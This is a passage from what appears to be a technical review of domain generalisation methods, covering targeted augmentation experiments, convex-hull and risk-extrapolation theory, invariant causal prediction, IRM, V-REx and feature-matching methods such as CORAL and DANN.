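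Generic augmentation gives the same model as no augmentation because it doesn't change the domain-dependent features. Domain-invariant augmentation breaks the link between habitat and label, so the fitted weight on habitat is zero and extra domains cannot reduce the error. Targeted augmentation removes the 500 spurious dimensions, so the model fits 5 weights from 200 domains.

The condition on $D$ in the guarantee for targeted augmentation requires at least 29 domains, even when the useful features have only one dimension. The tumour task has 3 training hospitals and the bird task has 9 microphones, so the guarantee covers neither. The wildlife task has 243 cameras, which is enough if the useful features have at most 11 dimensions. The guarantee also assumes that new domains come from the same distribution as the training domains, so it does not cover a camera in an unfamiliar kind of habitat.

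Gao and colleagues simulated the model with limited data, using the same dimensions and variance ratio. With 100,000 examples in total, the results followed the theory. With 5,000, generic augmentation reduced the error because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples. Domain-invariant augmentation also beat no augmentation when there were few domains, so discarding useful features can be worthwhile if this also removes enough misleading ones.

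### The experiments of 2023

The table gives results on cameras, hospitals and microphones absent from training. The tumour figures are accuracies, and the other two are macro F1 scores, which penalise both missed animals and false identifications and give every species equal weight.

| Training | Wildlife | Tumours | Bird calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| Mixup | 28.9 | 69.4 | 26.3 |
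| CutMix | 28.4 | 60.9 | Not tested |
| LISA | 29.6 | 73.6 | 29.4 |
| Best baseline | 33.3 | 75.3 | 31.8 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

The best baseline on both image tasks was RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen standard image changes. On bird calls, the best baseline was a random filter that removes high or low frequencies. Three algorithms that enforce invariance without augmentation gained at most half a point over ordinary training on any task.

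Mixup lowered the scores for wildlife and bird calls, and CutMix lowered them on both image tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that such methods can distort the object and other useful features, for example by mixing the shapes of cells. This could explain CutMix's result on tumours, but mixup also blends cells and raised accuracy on that task by 4 points.

On the wildlife data, generic augmentations improved the score at new cameras only about as much as their scores at the training cameras would predict. Targeted augmentation improved it by more than its training-camera score would predict, so only part of its gain came from making the classifier better everywhere.

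To test whether preserving habitat mattered, Gao and colleagues also pasted without regard to it:

| Training | Wildlife | Bird calls |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Pasting onto any background or region | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Pasting onto matching backgrounds or regions | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Keeping the habitat added 1.8 points on wildlife and 4.1 on bird calls over indiscriminate pasting, which itself beat no augmentation by 4.5 and 5.9 points. Most of the total gain therefore came from replacing the background at all. These results reverse the order in the theorems, where discarding habitat reduces performance more than leaving the spurious features in place, and agree better with the small simulation. The evidence supports the claim that keeping habitat improves on full randomisation, but not the stronger claim that full randomisation is worse than no augmentation.

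The wildlife rule needs less expertise than it seems to. Pasting animals only within the same country scored 36.7, almost the same as pasting them onto images from cameras that had recorded the species, so the training labels gave about as much habitat information as a map. The method still needs an outline of each animal, which existing detection models provided.

### Cropping and pretraining

Cropping improved classification in two studies, but neither isolates the value of habitat, because cropping changes the visible detail and the background together. In *To crop or not to crop*, Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) used a detector to cut animals out of camera-trap photographs and classified the crops. This improved macro F1 by around 25% on a very large dataset despite discarding most of the background, which appears to weaken the case for habitat. But a cropped animal also fills the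 input and shows more detail. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) gives this as one reason for its own gains from cropping, which averaged 5–10% on three datasets. Performance at new locations remained around 15% lower even with crops.

Pretraining reduces the benefit of targeted augmentation. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. Without targeted augmentation, CLIP scored 96.0% on tumours and 43.5 on wildlife, higher than the smaller networks scored with it. Targeted augmentation raised CLIP's scores to 97.1% and 45.5. The gain on tumours was 1.1 points, compared with 25.3 for the smaller network.

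In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) combined the two approaches in domain adaptation by pretraining on unlabelled data with generic augmentations, then fine-tuning on labelled data with targeted ones. Besides the wildlife and tumour tasks, they classified astronomical objects into 14 types from their changing brightness.

| Training | Wildlife | Tumours | Astronomical objects |
|---|---|---|---|
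| No pretraining or augmentation | 30.4 | 65.2% | 61.3% |
| Targeted augmentation only | 36.1 | 90.5% | 67.5% |
| Pretraining only | 31.2 | 91.4% | 67.8% |
| Both | 36.9 | 94.9% | 79.9% |

Pretraining alone matched targeting on tumours, even though nobody had specified that stain colour misleads, but it barely helped on wildlife. Qu and Xie attribute the difference to how easily generic changes make images from different domains resemble each other. By their measure, wildlife images that differed in both species and camera were slightly easier to confuse than images of different species from the same camera.

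They also describe how to design a targeted augmentation. The developer chooses a feature on which the domains differ, estimates its distribution in the new domain, and defines a transformation that changes this feature but keeps the label valid. For astronomical objects, the feature is redshift, the stretching of light from distant objects. Experts have labelled mainly near, bright objects, while most unlabelled objects are distant and faint. The augmentation simulates how a labelled object would look from farther away. For example, an object with redshift 0.2 gets a new redshift between 0.19 and 0.8, and the transformation adjusts its brightness, timing and wavelengths to match. This transformation can be derived from physics, which is possible for few image tasks.

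### Replacing expert knowledge

The obvious reply to Gao and colleagues is that someone must know which features mislead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, make this criticism and propose a single augmentation for every dataset. It mixes the Fourier amplitudes of a training image with those of an unlabelled image from the new domain, separately blends the pixels of the two images, and averages the results. With $\hat{x}_f$ for the amplitude mixture and $\hat{x}_p$ for the pixel mixture, the training image becomes

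$$\hat{x}=(1-\lambda_2)\,\hat{x}_f+\lambda_2\,\hat{x}_p.$$

This method scored 96.3% on tumours and 38.3 on bird calls, slightly above the hand-designed augmentations with or without pretraining. On wildlife it scored 36.3, below Gao and colleagues' 36.5 and Qu and Xie's 36.9. The choice of what to mix still mattered. Amplitude mixing alone raised a pretrained network's accuracy on tumours from 91.4% to 95.3%, while pixel blending alone reduced it to 69.8%. Because the method uses unlabelled data from the new domain in place of expert knowledge, it performs domain adaptation, not domain generalisation.

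Other work keeps domain information without requiring anyone to sort it. In a control experiment, *What's in a Latent?* (2025) gave a classifier its usual features plus the average features of a training domain. This gained 3% over the strongest baseline on Office-Home. The experiment used true domain labels, but the full method estimates groups when labels are missing. Long, Zhou and colleagues argue from theory in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) that domain-specific information can lower the error on a new domain. They describe each class by several clusters of features across domains instead of one, and perturb the parts of the network that they identify as carrying spurious correlations.

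Large models can also suggest which features mislead a model. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to propose a spurious feature behind each of a set of mistakes by models that answer questions about images. In one case, an umbrella led a model to call a sunny scene rainy. People then checked and refined the proposals, and an image generator produced scenes with and without the suspected feature. The researchers kept a case only if at least one model's accuracy differed by 30 percentage points or more between the two sets. This procedure tests whether a proposed feature misleads, but it relies on human review and a supply of known errors.

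Once someone has identified the feature, a generator can vary it. *DDB* (2025) uses a diffusion model to turn images with common combinations of label and spurious feature into images with rare ones. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) points out that standard corrections assume that the confounding features are annotated. Its method learns separate visual concepts from a large model's features and edits them to create new training images.

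Generated images can introduce misleading features of their own. *Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025) reports that adding generated fog and rain to clear daytime scenes did not significantly improve object detection in real bad weather, and sometimes made it worse. Detectors can learn artefacts such as physically impossible changes in fog density.

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, tested how much prior knowledge a generator needs. They selected chest X-rays so that sex predicted pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and then generated images with the opposite association to rebalance the data. They compared three ways of changing a patient's attributes:

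- The deterministic method changes the chosen attribute and holds the others fixed.
- The undirected method also changes any attribute statistically associated with it.
- The causal method changes only attributes that the chosen one affects, according to a diagram that the researchers supply.

In the diagram, age affects effusion, and both affect lung volume. When the researchers changed effusion, the undirected method also shifted the patient's apparent age by 9.7 years on average, compared with 3.8 for the causal method.

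Each resulting classifier's score was how often it ranked a patient with effusion above one without, where guessing gives 50%. Averaged over different amounts of labelling and bias, the score was 78.9% without generated images. Editing existing X-rays raised it to 79.8% with the deterministic method, 81.5% with the undirected one and 81.7% with the causal one. Knowing which attributes were related therefore helped more than knowing the direction of cause and effect. With complete labels, the three methods performed similarly. On a separate collection of X-rays, accuracy also rose, from 72.6% to between 75% and 77%.

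The causal method lost its advantage when its assumed causes were wrong. In a test on coloured digits with known causes, Ibrahim and colleagues reversed the arrows in the causal diagram, and the method then did no better than the worse of its two rivals on each measure. Even correct causal knowledge barely helped the X-ray classifier when every man in the training data was healthy and every woman had effusion. The classifier scored 50.3% without generated images and 52.7% with causally edited ones, because no training image showed effusion in a man or healthy lungs in a woman.

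## Which unseen domains lie within reach

If the training data contain X-rays only of healthy men and ill women, reweighting them can represent a hospital that treats these two groups in different proportions. It cannot represent a hospital that treats ill men, because no reweighting produces an X-ray of an ill man. Several theories of domain generalisation start from this difference and relate the error on a new domain to whether it lies between the training domains or, if not, how far outside them it is.

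### Three convex hulls

The convex hull of a set of points $z_1,\dots,z_m$ contains every weighted average of them:

$$\Big\{\sum_i \lambda_i z_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\lambda_i=1\Big\}.$$

The convex hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the convex hull of three points is the filled triangle. The points can be examples, distributions or settings of an underlying factor, matching the three senses of interpolation. Whether dusk lies between noon and midnight depends on which of these the points represent.

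| Hull of | What it contains, given noon and midnight photographs | Contains dusk? |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Double exposures | No |
| Distributions | Noon and midnight photographs in any proportion | No |
| Factors | Photographs taken at any hour in between | Yes |

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) use the hull of distributions in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*. They doubt that averaging two images means much, and they consider averaging the factors natural only for someone with a model of how the factors generate the data.

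The hull of factors still matters, as a toy problem shows. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Are All Unseen Data Out-of-Distribution?*, analyse a classifier that separates two classes by a threshold on one number. Suppose the classes centre on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a domain shifts both by the same amount. The training domains have shifts of 0 and 1.2. With unlimited data, the threshold settles at 0.6, and the error is 20% in both training domains. In a new domain with a shift of 0.6, which lies between the training shifts, the error is only 16%, although no mixture of the training domains has that distribution. At a shift of 1.6, outside the training range, the error is 26%. More data from the training domains cannot reduce it, because the threshold would still settle at 0.6.

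The same researchers trained networks to tell birds from cats in photographs that were upright or rotated by 60 degrees, then tested them on rotations from 30 to 150 degrees. More training images lowered the error for small rotations, but for large ones the error stayed high and sometimes rose. Zhang, Luo and colleagues propose to call data "out of distribution" only when they fall outside the hull of the training distributions. A rotation of 30 degrees should count as outside by that definition, but it lies between the two training angles, so the results fit the hull of factors better. Interpolating between factor values can't be relied on for every factor, since dusk falls between noon and midnight but has a red sky that neither has.

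### Distance from the hull of distributions

*Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) bounds the error on a new domain by its distance from the hull of training distributions. Two domains are compared by their $\mathcal{H}$-divergence, which is twice the largest difference between them in the share of examples that any one classifier from a given family labels positive. It ranges from 0 to 2.

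Let $\epsilon$ be the largest divergence between any two training domains. No two mixtures of the training domains can differ by more than $\epsilon$. If a classifier flags 10% of images at one hospital and 90% at another, it flags somewhere between 10% and 90% of any mixture. Leaving constants aside, the bound is

$$R_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \sum_i \pi_i R_i \;+\; \gamma \;+\; \epsilon \;+\; \eta.$$

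Here $R_i$ is the error on training domain $i$, and $\pi_i$ is that domain's weight in the mixture closest to the new domain. The distance from that mixture to the new domain is $\gamma$, which is zero when the new domain lies inside the hull. The last term, $\eta$, measures how much the correct labelling rule differs between the mixture and the new domain.

A classifier that detects red skies could flag every dusk photograph and none taken at noon or midnight. Then $\gamma=2$, and the bound is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. But if the encoder discards sky colour, no classifier on its features can use it, and $\gamma$ may be small. An encoder can therefore bring a domain within reach without any examples from that domain.

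Albuquerque and colleagues use the result to justify matching the training domains' features, which lowers $\epsilon$. They also note that more diverse training domains, including ones made by augmentation, can widen the hull and lower $\gamma$. The two aims can conflict, because diverse domains tend to have a larger $\epsilon$. A developer without data from the new domain cannot check $\gamma$ or $\eta$. The bound is also looser than necessary for an exact mixture of the training domains, labels included, because the error there is the weighted average of the training errors and so cannot exceed the largest of them.

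### Allowing negative weights

A model's error on a mixture of training domains is the weighted average of its errors on those domains, so it can't exceed the error on the worst one. If the errors on two domains are 0.1 and 0.3, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the second domain and has an error of 0.3. Preparing for every mixture is therefore the same as preparing for the worst training domain, which is the aim of Group DRO.

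Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, assume that new domains vary in the same directions as the training domains, but possibly further. They keep the requirement that the weights sum to 1 and let them fall to a negative limit $\lambda_{\min}$. The worst case over $m$ domains becomes

$$(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e+\lambda_{\min}\sum_e R_e.$$

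With a lower limit of −1 on the weights, the worst combination of training errors 0.1 and 0.3 is $-1\times0.1+2\times0.3=0.5$. If both errors were 0.35, every combination would equal 0.35, because the weights sum to 1. The method therefore ranks a model with errors of 0.35 and 0.35 above one with errors of 0.1 and 0.3, even though the first is worse on both training domains. Krueger and colleagues picture the error as a surface over the space of distributions. Equal training errors make that surface flat, so moving further in the same direction doesn't change the error. A simpler variant penalises the variance of the training errors.

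The original version of the coloured digits shows when this helps. Green digits are labelled high (5 to 9) 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Since $8\times0.8-7\times0.9=0.1$, the test domain lies on the line through the training domains, but far outside the segment between them. A classifier that uses only colour has errors of 0.2 and 0.1 in the training domains and $8\times0.2-7\times0.1=0.9$ in the test domain. A classifier that uses only shape has an error of 0.25 in all three domains, because a quarter of the labels are wrong.

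The colour classifier has the lower worst-case error over mixtures of the training domains, at 0.2. When the weights can go down to −1, its worst-case error rises to 0.3, and the shape classifier does better. So a small extrapolation is enough to select the classifier that still works under a much larger one.

Negative weights do not always describe a real domain. A weight of −1 on noon and 2 on midnight gives noon photographs a probability of −100%. Negative weights also only change how much existing images count, so they cannot produce a domain of dusk photographs from noon and midnight ones.

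### Extrapolation as a repeated game

With one new domain to prepare for, Rosenfeld and colleagues note, the worst case always sits at a corner of the allowed region, whether or not negative weights are allowed. The single-round problem therefore cannot explain why extrapolation should be harder than interpolation. They study a game with $T$ rounds instead. In each round:

1. The learner chooses a predictor.
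2. An adversary chooses weights on a fixed set of domains.
3. The learner incurs the weighted error and can use the result in later rounds.

The learner's regret is its total error minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. A learner with low regret can still have high error. If the best single predictor is wrong 30% of the time, so is a learner with zero regret.

When the adversary can only interpolate, the best achievable regret grows like $\log T$, and ERM on all the domains seen so far achieves this rate. When the adversary may use negative weights but must fix the sequence in advance, the best rate is $\sqrt{T}$. A noisy variant of ERM, which adds a random linear term to the total error before minimising, achieves it. If that adversary can instead react to each choice, it can make regret grow in proportion to $T$ against any algorithm.

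ERM and its noisy variant are therefore minimax-optimal, meaning that no algorithm has a better guaranteed rate against the worst sequence. Other methods can still do better on particular datasets or under further assumptions. The theorems require each domain's error to be a strongly convex function of the model's parameters, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Deep networks do not satisfy this condition.

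The gap between $\log T$ and $\sqrt{T}$ is modest as a growth rate, and Rosenfeld and colleagues describe it as not too large, but extrapolation can still require many more domains than interpolation. Ignoring constants, reducing the average regret per round to 0.01 takes about 650 domains for interpolation and 10,000 for extrapolation. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 9,100 and a million.

The computational gap arises because adding bowl-shaped (convex) functions with positive weights gives another bowl-shaped function, but subtracting one from another may not. Rosenfeld and colleagues use domains with errors such as $\beta^2$ and $\beta^4+\tfrac12\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the model's only parameter. Weights of 2 and −1 give $1.5\beta^2-\beta^4$, which is 0 at $\beta=0$, 0.5 at $\beta=1$ and −10 at $\beta=2$. A learner that starts near zero and moves downhill gets stuck at zero and misses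 the much lower values farther away.

The proof that the problem is hard in general encodes a graph problem in the errors of two domains. A learner that achieved slowly growing regret in polynomial time could estimate the size of a graph's largest stable set (a set of vertices with no edges between them) to within a factor of two. No polynomial-time algorithm can do that unless P = NP.

That assumption has not been refuted, but in October 2026 OpenAI refuted a stronger one, the exponential time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with $n$ variables, needs time $2^{cn}$ for some $c>0$. OpenAI's algorithm solves it in about $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), this result does not come close to giving subexponential algorithms for all problems in NP. The algorithm is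 also far from polynomial time, so the hardness theorem still holds.

The paper's description of the gap as "exponential" is no longer supported. NP-hardness never implied an exponential gap, and the stable-set problem can no longer be used to establish one. A 3-SAT formula can encode that problem with a number of variables proportional to the number of vertices, so the new 3-SAT algorithm also solves it in less than exponential time. The theorem still shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee slowly growing regret in every extrapolation game.

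### New images lie outside the hull of examples

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, object to explaining a network's success by interpolation. They count an input as interpolated if it lies in the convex hull of the training examples, and argue that this almost never happens to a new input with more than about 100 dimensions. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point is likely to fall in the hull only if the number of examples exceeds roughly $2^{d/2}/d$, which is about 11 trillion when $d=100$.

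Test images can also fall outside the convex hull of the training images when both are represented by learned features. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 features that a pretrained network computes for ImageNet photographs and kept a random selection of them. With 10 features, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of more than a million training images. With 20 features it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Adding back the other features cannot bring an image inside the hull, because a point inside the hull for all 512 features is also inside it for any subset of them.

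Having few underlying factors does not make interpolation easier either. Balestriero and colleagues constructed data governed by a single variable whose path curves through many dimensions, and the number of examples needed for interpolation still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the path spanned. Images of a rotating digit also follow a curved path, although a single angle determines each image.

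In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) found that every standard test image of MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of the corresponding training set, even though the training and test images come from the same distribution. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image lay about a quarter of the hull's diameter away. Hull membership therefore fails as a test of which domains are within reach, but distance to the hull may still be informative. Yousefzadeh cites earlier work in which the distances to the hulls of the ten digit classes, measured in 100 dimensions, could predict the label of more than 98.5% of MNIST test images.

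The objection also rules out the explanation that mixup helps by covering the test images. Mixup's blends lie inside the convex hull of the training examples, where almost no test image falls. Its benefits must come from how training on blends shapes the predictor outside that hull.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, a reply from 2022, suggests that networks may interpolate in a hidden space with few dimensions, which their features describe only indirectly. Yousefzadeh found no sign of such interpolation in a network's last 64 features. The reply allows for such evidence by distinguishing the hidden space from the features, but this distinction also makes its suggestion hard to test.

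The number of input dimensions doesn't affect the other two hulls. A new patch from a training hospital almost certainly falls outside the hull of examples, but its domain is one of the corners of the hull of distributions. In the hull of factors, dusk lies between noon and midnight however many pixels the camera has. The number of factors that vary does matter for this hull, however. Three hospitals span at most a triangle, so if stain, scanner, slide thickness and disease stage all vary independently, almost every new hospital lies outside it.

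### Domains as random draws

Some theories treat the training domains as random draws from a larger family instead of using their hull. These theories need limits on the family, since *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) shows that a standard form of guarantee is impossible without them. If each class follows a Gaussian distribution in every domain, a number of training domains proportional to the number of input dimensions is enough for linear predictors. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) defines the domain shattering dimension, which determines how many domains a given family requires. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) reports that more domains can partly make up for fewer examples in each, but that each domain still needs a fixed minimum number of examples.

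Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, add the geometry of the space of domains. They represent each domain $D$ by the distribution of its features and compare it with $\nu$, the average over the family. Their measure of invariance is

$$\mathrm{Inv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{C-1}},\qquad C=\max_D \int\Big(\frac{dD}{d\nu}\Big)^2 d\nu.$$

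If every domain matched the average, $C$ would be 1 and the invariance unlimited. In the two hospitals from the start of the report, 50% and 18% of patches had dark nuclei. If these hospitals made up the whole family in equal shares, an average of 34% of patches would have dark nuclei, giving $C\approx1.11$ and an invariance of about 3. If the features identified the hospital with certainty, $C$ would be 2 and the invariance 1.

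The bound limits the gap between the average error on the family's domains and the error on the training data. Some of its terms depend on the flexibility of the predictor and the number of examples per domain. The new term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{m\,\mathrm{Inv}^2\,K}},$$

where $m$ is the number of training domains, $K$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the feature space, and $\delta$ sets the probability that the bound fails. Curvature enters because, in a strongly curved space such as a small sphere, distributions with a given $C$ cannot be far apart. Replacing one training domain by another then changes the average error only slightly. On a sphere, halving the radius quadruples the curvature and halves the term.

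This measure covers only the features. The bound also assumes that the label given the features stays the same, which is not true of the two hospitals. A small gap does not guarantee a small error, because a useless representation can also be invariant.

Wang, Bai and colleagues tested the effect of the number of training domains, $m$, on PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG. They trained a ResNet-18 on one, two and three real domains, and then on six, adding three domains made by applying MixStyle to each pair of real ones. The gap between the error on the unseen domain and the average training error generally shrank as $m$ grew. Under the theory, doubling $m$ cuts the new term by about 29%, but only if the domains are independent draws. The MixStyle domains are not independent because they are built from the styles of the real ones, so the step from three to six domains is more a test of MixStyle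 than of the theorem.

The researchers report two exceptions. When photographs were the unseen domain in PACS, the gap fluctuated without a clear trend. When clip art was the unseen domain in Office-Home, the number of training domains made less difference. The researchers suggest opposite explanations. Photographs may be so similar to a training domain that extra domains hardly matter, whereas the training domains may cover clip art too poorly for their number to matter much. Both explanations are guesses made after the fact.

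In a separate test, Wang, Bai and colleagues placed the features on spheres of different sizes. Smaller spheres, which have higher curvature, usually gave smaller gaps, again except for photographs in PACS. But sphere size also affected how well the network fitted its training data, and a poor fit can shrink the gap by itself. A model with 40% training error and 45% test error has a smaller gap than one with 5% and 20%, though it is worse on both. The researchers therefore present the result as supporting evidence rather than proof that curvature causes the improvement.

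## Inferring invariance by comparing training domains

Suppose a purple tint goes with tumour in 90% of patches at one training hospital and in 60% at another, while dark nuclei go with tumour in 80% of patches at both. Comparing the hospitals shows that tint predicts tumour less consistently than dark nuclei do, a difference that pooling the data would hide. Several methods use such comparisons to estimate what is invariant. *Invariant Risk Minimization* contrasts this search for unknown invariances with augmentation, which enforces known ones.

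### Testing sets of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of causes. If no domain changes how an outcome arises from its direct causes, the distribution of the outcome given those causes is the same in every domain. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), searches for sets of variables with this property. One version works as follows:

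1. Take a set of variables, fit a linear regression of the outcome on them using the pooled data, and record the prediction errors.
2. Test whether the errors have the same mean and variance in every domain. Reject the set if they differ significantly at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
3. Repeat this for every possible set, including the empty one.
4. Report only the variables that belong to every accepted set.

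For example, suppose the dose of a carcinogen affects the size of a tumour, and the tumour releases a marker into the blood. If each variable is measured as a deviation from its average, size equals dose plus random noise, and marker equals size plus random noise. Both noise terms have variance 1 at hospitals A and B, but the dose has variance 1 at A and 4 at B. ICP then tests four sets of variables as predictors of tumour size.

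| Variables | Best rule at A | Best rule at B | Error variance at A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 and 5 | Rejected |
| Dose | dose | dose | 1 and 1 | Accepted |
| Marker | 0.67 × marker | 0.83 × marker | 0.67 and 0.83 | Rejected |
| Both | ½ dose + ½ marker | ½ dose + ½ marker | 0.5 and 0.5 | Accepted |

With enough patients, the tests accept two sets of variables, the dose alone and the dose with the marker. ICP reports the dose because it is the only variable in both sets. The marker improves prediction at both hospitals, but it is an effect of the tumour, and these data don't show that its relation to tumour size will stay the same elsewhere.

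The guarantee follows from the last step. Let $S^*$ be the set of direct causes and $\hat S$ the reported set. The test wrongly rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Whenever it accepts $S^*$, every reported variable must belong to $S^*$, so

$$P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee depends only on the test of $S^*$, so ICP needs no correction for the number of sets it tries. It covers false inclusions but not missed causes. With a single domain, for example, ICP has nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and ICP reports no causes. In simulations of 100 kinds of linear system, ICP kept false inclusions to about 5% or less, while every other method's rate reached at least 40% in some systems. ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

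Two domains can be enough to identify every cause in a linear Gaussian system, for instance if the second domain changes the noise in every variable except the outcome. But the guarantee fails if a domain changes the outcome's own mechanism. ICP then often rejects every set of variables and reports no causes. It may also accept a wrong set, but Peters and colleagues show that, under further conditions, the variables it reports are still direct or indirect causes with high probability.

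The number of sets doubles with each extra variable, so 20 variables give about a million. For data on 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues shortlisted ten candidate causes for each gene and tested sets of at most three, which leaves 176 sets per gene. In images, the useful variables are objects and shapes rather than individual pixels, so a method also has to learn the variables.

### One classifier for every domain

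Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns an encoder for this purpose. It looks for features on which a single classifier is the best possible in every training domain. With $R_e$ for the average error in domain $e$, the aim is

$$\min_{\phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{for every } e.$$

Under squared error or cross-entropy, the constraint means that the average label given the features is the same in every domain, wherever the domains' features overlap.

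Solving the problem exactly would require finding the best classifier in each domain for every candidate encoder. The practical version lets the encoder output the prediction itself, multiplies it by a dummy classifier $w=1$, and minimises

$$\sum_e\left[R_e(\phi)+\beta\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w\phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error in some domain, the derivative there is not zero. The rule $0.67\times\text{marker}$ is the best marker rule at hospital A and incurs no penalty there. At hospital B the best multiplier is 0.83, the derivative is −1.33, and the penalty is 1.78 before multiplication by $\beta$.

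The first image test of IRM used the original coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reverses in the test domain. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test domain, while IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grey images scored 73.0% in the test domain, so IRM had removed most of the influence of colour.

IRM can also handle differences in noise between domains that make ICP fail. In an example from the same paper, the variances of the cause and of the outcome's noise are both 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The best rule based on the cause is the same in both domains, so IRM's penalty for it is zero. But the rule's errors are larger in the second domain, so ICP rejects even the correct set of predictors.

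### Equal errors across domains

V-REx is the variance penalty from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. It minimises

$$\sum_e R_e+\beta\,\operatorname{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m).$$

On the coloured digits, the colour classifier's training errors (0.2 and 0.1) sum to 0.3 and have a variance of 0.0025. The shape classifier's error is 0.25 in both domains, which gives a sum of 0.5 and zero variance. If the method worked on error rates, it would select the shape classifier once $\beta$ exceeded $0.2/0.0025=80$.

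Requiring equal errors across domains is weaker than ICP's requirement that the whole distribution of prediction errors be the same. Krueger and colleagues nevertheless prove that equal errors are enough to identify causes in some settings. V-REx can also help when only the distribution of inputs changes, because it shifts the fit of a model with limited capacity toward domains where its error is high. IRM's constraint has no effect in that case, because the best prediction for each input is already the same in every domain.

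But V-REx cannot distinguish a domain that the model fits poorly from one that is inherently noisy. In the example with noise variances of 10 and 20, it penalises the correct rule for having unequal errors, and training can reduce the penalty by making predictions worse in the less noisy domain.

### Matching the features

Two older methods try to make the features themselves invariant. Both began in domain adaptation, but domain generalisation can use the same penalties to compare the training domains with each other.

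CORAL, short for correlation alignment, matches the features' covariances. For $d$ features with covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ in two domains, *Deep CORAL* (2016) uses the loss

$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_1-C_2\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose two features each have variance 1, with a covariance of 0.5 at one hospital and −0.5 at the other. The two off-diagonal entries differ by 1, so the loss is $2/16=0.125$. The loss ignores averages, so two domains can have zero loss while one has much higher feature values throughout. Since a useless encoder can also have zero loss, *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) trains with the CORAL and classification losses together.

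The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) can match more than covariances. Like FIXED, it trains the encoder against a domain classifier. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) updates both in one training step by placing a gradient reversal layer between them. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative constant on the way back, so the encoder is updated to increase the domain classifier's loss. A separate label classifier keeps the features useful for predicting labels. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) says the method aims for features that are both domain-invariant and discriminative.

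As the two hospitals at the start showed, these goals conflict when label rates differ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* proves this for two-class problems in which the label is a fixed function of the input. Let $d_Y$ be the distance between the label distributions of two domains and $d_Z$ the distance between their feature distributions, each measured as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $d_Y\ge d_Z$, the errors $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ of any classifier on these features satisfy

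$$\epsilon_A+\epsilon_B\ge\tfrac12\,(d_Y-d_Z)^2.$$

For hospitals with tumour rates of 50% and 10%, $d_Y\approx0.38$, so perfectly matched features imply a total error of at least 7%. This bound is loose, since the earlier argument gave 40% for the same rates, but it also covers imperfect matching. It holds even if each domain has its own encoder, so it also applies to methods that adapt the encoder after deployment. When the label rates are equal, the bound is zero and therefore uninformative.

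In four transfers between digit datasets with different label frequencies, DANN's accuracy on the new domain rose within ten iterations and then slowly fell, while its accuracy on the training domain kept improving. This pattern fits the theorem, although ordinary overfitting could also contribute.

The natural fix is to match the distribution of features given the label across domains, as *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* does. This is easier in domain generalisation than in adaptation, because every training domain has labels.

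### When IRM keeps a misleading feature

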